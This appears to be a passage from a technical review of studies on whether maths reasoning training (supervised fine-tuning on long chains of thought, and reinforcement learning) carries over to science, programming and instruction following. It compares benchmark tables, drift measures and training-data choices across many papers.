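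Ye and colleagues see LIMO as a case of elicitation. They trained the older Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same 817 examples, and it reached only 60.4% on MATH500, compared with LIMO's 94.8%. They attribute the gap to the newer model's better pretraining. They compared the two models only on maths tests, so the result doesn't establish that the gain in science also depends on pretraining, though that seems likely.

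### Rewriting the solutions

The Mistral and Qwen experiments differ in model, size, data and previous training, so they can't isolate the effect of chain length. Zhou and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the s1.1 solutions to an average of about 419 tokens and trained the same starting model on the rewritten versions. The resulting model scored lower than the starting model on seven of the eight tests. Zhou and colleagues describe it as consistently worse, but it gained 3.5 points on the eighth test, GPQA-Diamond.

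This is weaker evidence about transfer than it looks, because the model trained on short solutions didn't improve at maths either, so it had no new maths skill to transfer. A comparison by Ye and colleagues has the same problem. They trained the starting model on 100,000 short maths solutions, and its GPQA-Diamond score fell from 48.0 to 25.8, about what random guessing would give, but its MATH500 score also fell, from 79.4 to 59.2. The Mistral experiment is better evidence, because that model clearly got better at maths and still gained nothing elsewhere.

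GPT-4o's rewriting also replaced DeepSeek-R1's style with its own, and other work suggests that it matters which model writes the traces. When Muennighoff and colleagues switched from Gemini's traces to DeepSeek-R1's on the same 1,000 questions, the score rose from 26.7 to 50.0 on AIME 2025 and from 56.6 to 60.6 on GPQA-Diamond. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), traces written by the model being trained worked better than traces from the stronger DeepSeek-R1. The difference Li and colleagues found between students of DeepSeek-R1 and students of gpt-oss-120b also suggests that the teacher matters, since both teachers had answered the same questions correctly.

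Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Short Chain-of-Thought Mixture Supervised Fine-Tuning*, repeated the rewriting with a different model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which shortened the s1.1 traces while keeping their logical structure and key steps. They then trained the same starting model on the long traces, the short ones or a mixture, and also tried mixtures with two other kinds of short trace. Answer lengths here are in characters.

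| Training text | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond | Average answer on GPQA-Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77.4 | 47.5 | 2,023 |
| Short traces, structure kept | 82.6 | 49.0 | 3,962 |
| Long traces | 92.4 | 59.1 | 56,041 |
| Long traces and short ones, structure kept | 94.6 | 61.1 | 21,996 |
| Long traces and freely compressed ones | 85.4 | 53.5 | 31,204 |
| Long traces and ones written with the answer in view | 91.0 | 43.3 | 47,929 |

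With this more careful rewriting, short traces no longer did any harm, so the losses in Zhou's experiment probably came from the way GPT-4o wrote and not simply from brevity. But the short traces still added only 1.5 points on GPQA-Diamond, or three questions, compared with 11.6 for the long ones. Short versions from two different writers have now both helped far less than the original solutions. The training data in the last row of the table raised the MATH500 score by 13.6 points but lowered the GPQA-Diamond score by 4.2, so training data shouldn't be judged by maths alone.

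### One writer for both lengths

In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) avoided rewriting by having their teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, answer the same prompts both with and without a long trace. For one problem about a limit, the short answer had 1,417 characters and the long one 11,225. They trained Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes on 300,000 maths problems with either the short or the long answers, then tested them on general tasks. The multiple-choice tests covered common sense, elementary science and miscellaneous knowledge, and the open-ended ones covered reading comprehension and following instructions.

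| Weights | Multiple choice, short | Multiple choice, long | Open-ended, short | Open-ended, long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 45.7 | 30.8 | 31.8 | 8.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 62.9 | 54.8 | 50.8 | 38.3 |
| 3 billion | 70.0 | 69.5 | 59.8 | 48.6 |
| 7 billion | 76.5 | 83.2 | 66.5 | 60.4 |
| 14 billion | 81.5 | 90.3 | 70.8 | 69.2 |

Compared with short solutions, training on long ones gave better multiple-choice results only in the two largest student models, and worse open-ended results at every size. Language models judged whether each final answer matched the correct one, so misplaced answers are less likely to explain these differences than they would be with a strict scoring program.

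For larger models on multiple-choice questions, this supports the claim that long chains transfer better than short ones, and Ren and colleagues later saw the same contrast in other base models. It doesn't support the claim for smaller models, or for tasks that need little reasoning. Boizard and colleagues attribute the losses to the reasoning format, since students trained on short maths answers did not show them. But when they trained on general prompts instead, long answers improved the open-ended results at every model size, so the harm seems to come from combining long traces with maths-only data. The teacher may also have been right more often when it reasoned at length, so the long answers may have been more accurate than the short ones.

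### Do longer answers explain the gain?

Long-chain training makes a model write more on every subject, and the extra length alone may explain the gain. LIMO's results partly fit this explanation. On HumanEval, its responses grew by only a third, and it solved just two more of the 164 problems than the starting model.

In a further test, Yu and colleagues compared models at nearly the same answer length. They took the model trained on both long traces and structure-preserving short ones and told it to think briefly. Its answers on GPQA-Diamond shrank to 4,125 characters, about as long as those of the model trained only on short traces. It scored 52.0, while the short-trace model scored 49.0 and the starting model 47.5. Without the instruction, it had scored 13.6 points above the starting model, so only about a third of the gain remained. Most of the gain therefore seems to need long answers,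 although the instruction changed the model's style as well as its answer length, by making it use the short style from its training data.

Long answers alone don't guarantee a higher score, though. Muennighoff and colleagues trained one version of their model on traces cut off at 4,096 tokens, which removed the end of 74% of them. On GPQA-Diamond, this version wrote nearly twice as much as the one trained on complete traces (6,841 thinking tokens against 3,568) but scored slightly lower (52.5 against 53.0). The model in the last row of Yu's table wrote more than 20 times as much as the starting model and did worse. LIMO and s1.1 wrote almost the same amount on CRUX, but LIMO scored 11.6 points higher.

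Extra tokens also seem to help less without the fine-tuning. Muennighoff and colleagues sampled up to 64 answers to each question from the starting model and took the most common one, but this still scored lower than their first fine-tuned model. The comparison isn't quite equal, because separate attempts cannot build on one another as the steps of one long trace can.

Several groups have compared models under a fixed limit on output tokens, mostly in maths. *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model from which LIMO and s1.1 were trained, beat reasoning models of the same size on MATH500 when each had less than about 1,000 tokens. According to *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), Phi-4 scored 78.9% on basic maths with an average of 379 tokens. Phi-4-reasoning, which Microsoft made from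 Phi-4, scored 72.2% with 6,066 tokens and 53.5% when limited to 1,024. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), Qwen3-8B did better on GSM8K with thinking mode off than on, even when it had twice as many tokens for thinking mode.

The advantage of short answers shrinks or reverses as the token limit rises. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) compared models with and without written thinking at similar token counts. Models that skipped the thinking were usually more accurate on a single attempt at low token counts, but models that used it did better at around 3,500 tokens. On LiveCodeBench, thinking gave better accuracy even at low token counts.

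A low token limit can make a long-chain model look worse at reasoning than it is, because a response cut off mid-trace often contains no answer. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) limited Qwen3.5-4B to 4,096 tokens, and it failed to finish 96% of its responses on GPQA-Diamond. When they closed each unfinished trace and asked for an answer, accuracy rose by 56.2 points. A fair test of LIMO at equal length would therefore have to prompt both LIMO and its starting model for an answer when they reach the limit, on science questions as well as maths.

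Zavidnyi and colleagues also found that the response length a model learns in maths carries over to other subjects. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on maths with RL and stopped every attempt at 8,192 tokens. Its average response shrank from about 11,150 tokens to 4,560 on GPQA-Diamond and from 38,320 to 8,310 on LiveCodeBench, even with the limit raised to 64,000. At that higher limit, its accuracy fell by only 2.2 points on GPQA-Diamond and 1.0 on LiveCodeBench, but by 24.6 on AIME. Supervised fine-tuning on artificially shortened traces had a similar effect on AIME, but fine-tuning on naturally short traces did not. Science questions therefore seem to need much less writing than hard maths, which fits Yu's finding that the model trained on the mixture beat the one trained only on long traces while writing answers less than half as long.

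## An audit of maths-trained models, and the comparison with reinforcement learning

A model that learns from a teacher's maths solutions may get worse at other tasks because it trained only on maths, or because it trained on text it would not have written itself. Reinforcement learning on the same maths problems helps separate the two causes, because the model trains on its own attempts.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) made the comparison well known with *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, though they did not train on ordinary maths solutions. Their model, which reads text and images, learned a navigation task and a card game in which it had to combine four cards into an expression equal to 24. During training the jack, queen and king each counted as 10, and in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. RL improved accuracy under the new rules, while SFT lowered it. The test was a variant of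 the training task, which is much less of a change than going from maths to science. The RL runs started from a model that had already had some SFT, because without it the model did not keep to the required output format.

### The same maths problems, learned two ways

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared SFT with RL on ordinary maths. They collected 47,000 problems and trained the base model Qwen3-14B-Base on them in three separate runs. Two runs used SFT on correct solutions from Qwen3-32B, one with long traces written with its thinking mode on and the other with short traces written with it off. The third used RL, with 16 attempts at each problem. The table gives percentage accuracy.

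| Test | Content | Before training | SFT, long traces | SFT, short traces | RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | Competition maths | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition maths | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 | Competition maths | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | Competition maths | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
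| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | Planning, multiple choice | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | Exams for health specialists | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| CoQA | Conversation about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| HaluEval | Spotting invented content | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

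RL improved the model on all twelve tests. SFT on long traces improved it on five and made it worse on the other seven, including one of the maths tests. In science the two methods were only 1.8 points apart, or about four questions. They differed far more in programming and on the last four tests, which Huan and colleagues call non-reasoning tasks because they need little working out.

The three runs used the same problems but differed in most other ways. Each SFT run made one and a half passes through the data, or about 70,000 traces, while the RL run generated over a million attempts. The learning rate, which scales the size of each update, was 50 times higher for SFT. Such a gap is common, but it could account for some of the damage. Other researchers have since argued that the SFT runs, at about 140 updates each, were too short to judge the method by.

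### Lost ability or unreadable answers

Another result in the same paper changes how the SFT scores look. The researchers also tested Qwen3-14B, the finished model that its developer made from the same base. Users can turn its thinking mode on or off without changing the weights. Turning it on lowered the model's score from 90.5 to 42.9 on IFEval, from 44.1 to 2.6 on CoQA, and from 70.7 to 5.5 on HaluEval.

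The finished model probably scored low in thinking mode because the scoring software treated the thinking text as part of the answer, or because the response hit its length limit before giving an answer. Turning on a mode can't remove a model's ability to follow instructions. The student trained on long traces scored 42.3, 1.7 and 2.3 on these tests, close to the finished model in thinking mode, so much of the student's apparent loss may have the same cause.

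In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asked for the request to be repeated word for word, with nothing before it, and then for a resignation email. The student trained on long traces opened with "Okay, so I need to write an email", then wrote more than 3,000 tokens repeatedly reconsidering what the user wanted. The RL-trained model repeated the request and wrote the email. A user would call the first response a failure whatever the cause, but the student may still have been able to do the task.

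The thinking format doesn't explain all the losses, though. The student trained on short traces had no long thinking to imitate, and it still fell to 41.4 on IFEval and 3.3 on HaluEval. It may have learned to answer every request as if it were a maths problem, or lost some of the ability. The programming loss is also hard to explain by the format, because thinking raised the finished model's score on LiveCodeBench from 51.8 to 81.0, while SFT on long traces lowered the student's from 29.7 to 21.9.

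### The Transferability Index

To compare models that start from different places, Huan and colleagues define a Transferability Index. They sort the tests into three groups, which are the four maths tests, the next four (other reasoning) and the last four (non-reasoning). For a group of $n$ tests, the relative gain is

$$G = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( \frac{s'_i}{s_i} - 1 \right)$$

where $s_i$ is the score on test $i$ before training and $s'_i$ the score after it. A rise from 40 to 50 counts as 25%. The index divides the relative gain on other tests by the relative gain on maths:

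$$\text{Index} = 100 \times \frac{G_{\text{other tests}}}{G_{\text{maths}}}$$

An index of 100 means that the model gained as much elsewhere as in maths, in relative terms, and a negative index means that it got worse elsewhere (so long as it improved at maths). Applying the formula to the scores above gives this for other reasoning:

| Relative gain | SFT, long traces | RL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA-Diamond | +31% | +35% |
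| LiveCodeBench | −26% | +37% |
| ACPBench | +541% | +511% |
| HeadQA | −7% | +7% |
| Average of the four | +135% | +148% |
| Average on maths | +157% | +176% |
| **Index** | **86** | **84** |
| **Index without ACPBench** | **−1** | **15** |

By this measure, SFT transferred very slightly better than RL, which is the opposite of the paper's conclusion. The 2025 version of the paper prints 68.6 for SFT and 79.6 for RL. These don't follow from its own scores, although its figure for the student trained on short traces, 741.5, does. (The SFT student also scored 68.6 on ACPBench, so someone may have copied the wrong number.)

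ACPBench accounts for nearly all of both results because the base model scored only 10.7 on it. From that baseline, each extra point counts as a gain of more than 9%, compared with about 2% on GPQA-Diamond. The gain may also have little to do with reasoning. A score that low on a multiple-choice test suggests that the base model often failed to give a readable answer, and all three trained versions scored between 65 and 70. Without ACPBench, SFT shows no transfer on average and RL shows some, which fits the separate scores better.

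A small gain in maths also distorts the index, because the index divides by that gain. On the non-reasoning tests, SFT on short traces lowered the model's score by 45% on average, and SFT on long traces lowered it by 65%. Yet the index is −250 for short traces and −41 for long ones, because the model trained on short traces improved so little at maths.

RL's index on the non-reasoning tests is 29, but most of it comes from CoQA, where the base model scored 10.0. Without CoQA, RL's index falls to about 5, while SFT's only moves from −41 to −37. So RL roughly preserved the model's scores on these tests while SFT lowered them, but the evidence that RL improved them is weak.

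### What the audit of released models found

Before the controlled study, Huan and colleagues tested over 20 open models that other groups had trained for reasoning. The table lists six that show the range of results. The last column gives each model's IFEval score before and after its reasoning training.

| Model | Method | Starting model | Index, other reasoning | Index, non-reasoning | IFEval |
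| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenThinker2-7B | SFT | Instruction-tuned | 24.6 | −34.6 | 80.0 → 47.7 |
| s1.1-32B | SFT | Instruction-tuned | 13.4 | −36.8 | 79.1 → 52.8 |
| LIMO-32B | SFT | Instruction-tuned | 16.8 | −6.7 | 79.1 → 75.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SFT | Base | 33.4 | −3.1 | 32.2 → 46.3 |
| SimpleRL-7B | RL | Base | 10.0 | 11.4 | 47.4 → 48.4 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | RL | Base | 15.8 | −6.8 | 83.8 → 59.8 |

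According to the paper's summary, most models that succeed in maths fail to transfer their gains. This holds for SFT models on the non-reasoning tests, where all nine in the comparison have a negative index, but eight of the nine have a positive index on other reasoning tests. The exception is s1.1-7B, a small student model that also gained little in maths. LIMO's score on GPQA-Diamond rose from 40.4 to 62.3, a larger gain than other groups measured for the same model.

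The two methods also had different starting points. All the RL models came from base models, while seven of the nine SFT models came from instruction-tuned ones, which start with higher scores on tests like IFEval and so have much further to fall. OpenThinker2-7B and SimpleRL-7B finished within a point of each other on IFEval, but OpenThinker2-7B had fallen 32 points from its starting score. DeepSeek's distilled model, one of the two SFT models that started from a base model, got better at following instructions.

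RL did not always protect other abilities either. DAPO-Qwen-32B lost 24 points on IFEval and 27 on HaluEval, while LIMO lost 3 and 6. The two models still score equally on the index, because it divides by the relative gain in maths, and DAPO-Qwen-32B's gain was enormous relative to its very low starting scores (3.7 on AIME 2025).

The fairest pair in the audit involves General-Reasoner, a model trained by RL from Qwen3-14B-Base on 232,000 questions in maths, chemistry, business and other subjects. Huan and colleagues trained an SFT version from the same base on the same questions. The SFT model did better on AIME 2024 (35.0 against 24.4), but the RL model did better on every test outside maths, including IFEval (72.0 against 31.7). The RL model still scored 16.5 points lower than the base model on MC-TACO. The paper reports the RL model's index on non-reasoning tests as +38.9, but the listed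 scores give about −6. Because the training questions cover so many subjects, this pair is better evidence about SFT and RL in general than about transfer from maths.

### How far each method moves the model

Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to drift, meaning that SFT moves the model further from its original state. One of their measures is the KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities $P$ and $Q$ for the next token $v$:

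$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. If one model is split 50–50 between two tokens, the divergence is about 0.08 when the other is split 70–30 and about 0.37 when it is split 90–10. The measured divergences from the base model on MATH500 were close to these values, at 0.084 for the RL-trained model and 0.372 for the student trained on short traces. On IFEval, which neither model had trained for, they were 0.019 and 0.283, so SFT had also changed how the model answered requests unrelated to maths.

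A second measure is how highly the base model would have ranked each token that a trained model writes. RL moved tokens by about one place on average, and SFT on short traces moved them by 10.6. On a short algebra problem, the base model would have ranked 15 of the RL-trained model's tokens differently, mostly words such as "define" and "Now", and 390 of the SFT student's, including many instances of "Wait" and "Alternatively". The two counts aren't directly comparable, because the SFT student's answer was several times as long.

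The evidence from the model's internal activations is weaker. The researchers projected each layer's activations onto the two directions in which they vary most, averaged the results over the layers, and measured how far that average had moved from the base model's.

| Model | Movement, maths | Movement, other reasoning | Movement, non-reasoning | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RL | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 | 70.0 |
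| SFT, long traces | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 | 42.3 |
| SFT, short traces | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 | 41.4 |
| Finished Qwen3-14B, thinking off | 40.4 | 13.9 | 129.8 | 90.5 |

RL moved the model least in every group. But on the non-reasoning tasks, SFT on long traces moved it hardly any further, and the resulting model did far worse. The finished Qwen3-14B moved furthest and scored best. Whether movement does harm therefore depends on where the model ends up, and Qwen's developers had trained theirs on a lot of general instruction data.

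### Why a model's own text may protect it

The ICML 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* identifies on-policy training as the key to transfer, whether the training uses RL or supervised learning. Supervised training is on-policy if, for example, the model writes several solutions, a program keeps the correct ones, and the model then learns to reproduce those.

An example shows why this would limit drift. Suppose a model opens its solutions with "Let" 60% of the time and with "Hmm" once in a thousand, and the teacher always opens with "Hmm". Under SFT, that token adds 6.9 to the loss, so training strongly raises its probability, even though "Let" may work just as well. Under RL, the model would produce "Hmm" only about once in a thousand attempts. RL mostly rewards outputs the model already produces fairly often, and shifts probability among them.

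Two other papers from 2025 reached similar conclusions by studying forgetting, the loss of old abilities during new training. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal) compared models that had learned a new task equally well and found that RL preserved more of their earlier abilities. Models forgot more the further they moved from the original model, as measured by KL divergence on the new task. In a small experiment with images, SFT on target answers constructed to solve the task with the least possible divergence caused even less forgetting than RL did, which is good evidence that the distance matters more than the algorithm.

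*Retaining by Doing*, by Chen, Razin and colleagues, found that on-policy data is the part of RL responsible for the difference. The way of computing the reward signal did not explain it, and neither did the explicit penalty that many RL recipes include for moving away from the original model. The controlled study by Huan and colleagues fits this, because its RL-trained model stayed close to its base even with the penalty switched off. *Retaining by Doing* also suggests, as a remedy, training on text the model wrote somewhat earlier, which takes less computation than generating new text at every step.

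*One-Token Rollout* (2025) brings elements of reinforcement learning into supervised fine-tuning (SFT). At each position in a demonstration, the model samples several candidates for the next token, and the demonstration's token determines their reward. The method did better than standard SFT in maths, programming and general reasoning. This result is consistent with the earlier finding that student models learn well from traces in their own style.

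On-policy data can explain why the RL-trained model forgot less, with its IFEval score staying at 70.0, but not why its LiveCodeBench score rose by 11 points. RL on maths must also have taught the model something useful for programming, or brought out something it could already do. A better answer format may have helped too, since Lyu found that format accounted for most of the apparent gains outside maths in several RL-trained models.

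### Where reinforcement learning fails to carry over

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) was less favourable to RL. It compared 18 open RL-trained models with the models they were trained from, on 16 tests in maths, programming, medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the domains the RL had covered and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

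Results varied widely between the models behind these averages. DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, trained only on maths, gained 5.1 points in maths and 1.7 elsewhere. Two other models of the same size, one trained on maths and the other on maths and programming, got significantly worse outside their training domains. Absolute_Zero_Reasoner-Coder-7B gained 30.1 points in programming and lost 23.3 elsewhere. If the averages weight all 18 models equally, this model accounts for more than half of the gain and about 40% of the loss.

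Different starting models probably explain much of the disagreement with Huan and colleagues. Huan's RL run started from a base model that had never learned to answer questions in a set format, so almost any training would have raised some scores. Hu and colleagues mostly chose models whose starting versions could already follow instructions, and seven of the 18 started from DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models. Those had already learned to write long traces, which left less for RL to bring out.

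Hu and colleagues also ran RL themselves to remove the effect of mixed training data. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B separately on 40,000 problems in maths, in programming, and in knowledge-based subjects. Gains in maths carried over to programming and vice versa, but neither carried over to law, finance or medicine. Training on the knowledge-based subjects did help with maths and programming. The researchers attribute these results to the structure of the reasoning, since maths and code both proceed by exact steps, while a legal question may require weighing conflicting evidence. They found the same pattern with a different RL algorithm, with longer training and with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

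A lack of knowledge could explain the pattern equally well. A model with 1.5 billion weights holds little knowledge of law or medicine, and training on maths doesn't add any. The larger model in the controlled study did improve on HeadQA after RL on maths, but only by 2.6 points, compared with 15.1 on GPQA-Diamond. In both papers, then, RL on maths helps more with some subjects than others, and the final version of *Breaking Barriers* says only that the gains "generalize inconsistently".

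RL's advantage over SFT seems to hold across languages too. In *Beyond English-Centric Training*, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Base with each method and found that reasoning transferred from one language to others better with RL.

Even on-policy training can erode other abilities in agents, which act over many turns. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) used four simulated environments: an online shop, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a household and a science laboratory. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by RL in one environment at a time and tested it in the other three. In early experiments, scores in the unfamiliar environments fell as the score in the training environment rose.

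Training on Sokoban gave better results in the laboratory than training in the household did, even though the household and the laboratory involve similar actions. Resemblance between environments therefore did not determine how much training harmed performance elsewhere. Liu and colleagues found that transfer correlated with how much information the agent had to process at each turn and how much planning the task required. To test the first factor, they added irrelevant details to what the agent saw during training, and its results in other environments improved. The evidence about planning is only a correlation across four environments.

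Their results also suggest that SFT is useful before RL. When the model first trained on demonstrations from several environments, its scores in those environments stayed stable during later RL in another one, but its scores in environments without demonstrations dropped significantly. Letting the model think step by step during RL did not reliably improve its scores in the training environment, but it greatly helped preserve its scores in the others.

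## Longer training, better traces and larger models

Huan and colleagues trained the SFT students in their comparison for only one and a half passes over the maths traces. In April 2026, Ren and colleagues tested whether that was long enough. They first trained Qwen3-14B-Base for one pass over 20,480 long maths traces, and transfer looked just as weak. The model's AIME 2024 score tripled, from 14.7 to 44.3, but LiveCodeBench rose only from 37.5 to 42.2, and IFEval fell from 64.2 to 54.3. When they trained the same model for eight passes, it ended far above its starting level in programming and science, and slightly above it in following instructions.

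### The dip and the recovery

The table follows the eight-pass run. One pass takes 80 updates.

| Passes | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval | Average GPQA-Diamond answer (tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| ¼ | 68.2 | 14.8 | 28.3 | 36.1 | 23,100 |
| ½ | 88.3 | 37.4 | 39.2 | 46.2 | 19,700 |
| 1 | 91.3 | 43.3 | 49.0 | 59.6 | 16,400 |
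| 2 | 93.7 | 48.3 | 52.7 | 63.5 | 12,600 |
| 4 | 95.1 | 53.8 | 60.9 | 67.6 | 9,500 |
| 8 | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 | 9,000 |

Three runs with different random seeds gave nearly the same curve. (The paper puts the untrained model's GPQA-Diamond score at 44.1 in its main results and 41.8 in its appendix, so differences of two points on that test mean little.)

Most of the early fall probably comes from answers that were cut off at the 32,768-token limit, because the student learned to write at length before it learned to stop. After a quarter of a pass through the training data, the average GPQA-Diamond answer was 23,100 tokens long. If the answers that did finish averaged 5,000 tokens, about two thirds of all answers must have hit the limit, usually without reaching a conclusion.

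Learning to stop can't explain the whole curve, though. Before training, the model averaged 1,000 tokens per answer, so at most 3% of its answers can have hit the limit. The final student beat that model by 19 points on GPQA-Diamond and 18 on LiveCodeBench, but its answers were nine times as long, so some of the gain may come from the extra writing.

The researchers also counted phrases that signal a change of mind, such as "wait" and "hold on". The untrained model used fewer than one per thousand tokens in its GPQA-Diamond answers. After half a pass, the student used 15 in its correct answers and 26 in its wrong ones, and by the end it used 9 or 10 in both. On one geometry problem, for example, the student after half a pass derived an equation it couldn't solve, noted several times that it was stuck, and ran out of tokens. The final student solved the same problem in two ways, got conflicting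 results, then found and corrected its arithmetic error.

Instruction following recovered less reliably than the other skills. After the same training, Granite-4.1-8B-Base rose from 7.8 to 43.8 on LiveCodeBench but fell from 55.2 to 42.3 on IFEval. Ren and colleagues removed the thinking text before scoring IFEval, while Huan and colleagues' software probably scored it along with the answer, so longer training isn't the only reason for the better result on Qwen3-14B.

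More training eventually lowers scores, but only with aggressive learning-rate settings. With a gradually decreasing learning rate, sixteen passes over the training data gave about the same scores as eight. With the learning rate doubled and held constant, the LiveCodeBench score peaked at 51.3 after four passes and fell to 30.9 after sixteen. The AIME 2024 score also fell, from 56.7 to 37.0.

### Repeating examples or adding new ones

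Eight passes involve both more updates and more repetition. Four of the runs on Qwen3-14B-Base help to separate the two.

| Training data | Traces per update | Updates | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 traces, once | 256 | 80 | 44.3 | 42.2 | 44.6 | 54.3 |
| 20,000 traces, once | 32 | 640 | 48.0 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 59.8 |
| 2,500 traces, eight times | 32 | 640 | 61.7 | 51.7 | 59.9 | 63.4 |
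| 20,000 traces, eight times | 256 | 640 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |

Making eight times as many updates in a single pass added only two to six points. Repetition helped much more. The model trained on 2,500 traces eight times beat the model trained on 20,000 once by 13 points on GPQA-Diamond, although both processed the same amount of text. Variety also helped, since the model trained on all 20,000 traces eight times did best, but it processed eight times as much text as either of the two runs above it in the table.

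Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found the same advantage at more extreme ratios. They trained Olmo3-7B for 51,200 updates, each on one trace. Making 128 passes over 400 traces beat making one pass over 51,200 traces by 12 to 26 points on AIME and GPQA-Diamond, even though they had chosen the learning rate that worked best for the single pass.

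The main training data mixed maths, programming, instruction following and conversation, so these runs don't test transfer from one subject to others. But a breakdown of Olmo's GPQA-Diamond answers shows what repetition changed.

| Training | Answers that finished | Correct, out of all answers | Correct, out of finished answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51,200 traces, once | 30.8% | 13.3% | 43.0% |
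| 12,800 traces, four times | 61.6% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| 3,200 traces, 16 times | 98.6% | 40.0% | 40.6% |

(The paper's main results give lower overall accuracies for the same three settings, from 11.5% to 34.0%.) Accuracy tripled, but accuracy among finished answers hardly changed, so the model mainly learned to finish its answers. Its reasoning may also have improved somewhat, because the few answers that finished after a single pass were probably to easier questions, while the last row includes nearly all the questions, even the hard ones.

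A maths-only version of the experiment is closer to a test of transfer. With correct traces from Qwen3-8B and a smaller budget of 6,400 updates, going from one pass to 16 raised Olmo's GPQA-Diamond score from 3.0 to 23.4. With traces that ended in wrong answers, the score rose from 4.5 to 29.3. These questions have four options, so both final scores are close to chance. Repetition had again taught the model to produce an answer, but these scores are almost no evidence of its ability in science.

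Kopiczko and colleagues suggest repeating the data until the model has memorised it, meaning that its top guess is right for nearly every token in the training traces. In the mixed-data runs, Olmo guessed 98% of tokens correctly after 16 passes and 100% after 32, and its average score levelled off at about 39%. The smaller Qwen3-4B memorised the data sooner, but its score then fell from 29.1% after eight passes to 12.4% after 128. Olmo's loss on traces it had not seen kept rising, which developers normally take as a sign to stop training. The researchers can't explain why memorising a few hundred traces helps, but they suggest that repetition may elicit reasoning the model could already do by making it more confident.

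### Four training sets

Ren and colleagues trained the same models on four sets of about 20,000 examples to find out which part of the training data matters. The default set pairs each maths problem with a long trace and a tidy solution, both written by Qwen3-32B. The second set keeps the solutions but not the traces. The third has the same problems with solutions written by people, which are often short and sometimes skip steps. The fourth also uses long traces from Qwen3-32B, but for Countdown puzzles instead of maths problems. The table gives the final scores for Qwen3-14B-Base.

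| Training set | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77.8 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Maths, long traces | 95.1 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
| Maths, tidy solutions only | 82.4 | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
| Maths, human solutions | 74.8 | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 59.0 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, long traces | 91.5 | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 65.4 | 61.3 |

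The first two sets differ only in the trace, so this comparison is cleaner than the earlier experiments in which a second model rewrote long traces as short ones. Removing the trace lowered scores by 15 points on both LiveCodeBench and GPQA-Diamond. The long traces also gave the model far more text to learn from, so the comparison doesn't show which feature of them helped. But the model trained on tidy solutions was slightly better at following instructions and much less likely to comply with harmful requests. Long traces also didn't improve every model's programming. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 31.0 on LiveCodeBench with them and 31.8 without.

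Comparing the tidy solutions with the human ones is meant to isolate the effect of quality. Training on the human solutions made the 14B model worse on every test in the table, including the two maths tests, and nearly halved its LiveCodeBench score. But the two sets also differ in who wrote them, and Chandra and colleagues had found that models learn more easily from model-written text. Whether quality or authorship explains the drop, Ren and colleagues point out that earlier studies of SFT often used human solutions from the same collection, so some of their failures to transfer may be due to the data.

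### Countdown as a test of a general procedure

Of the test sets in these experiments, Countdown comes closest to testing procedure alone. Suppose the numbers are 3, 6, 8 and 25, the target is 69, and the player must use each number once. The player might start with 25 × 3 − 6 = 69, but this leaves the 8 unused, so they have to go back. Working backwards from the target helps. Since 69 = 3 × 23, the player can try to make 23 from 6, 8 and 25. They can do this with 25 + 6 − 8, so the answer is (25 + 6 − 8) × 3.

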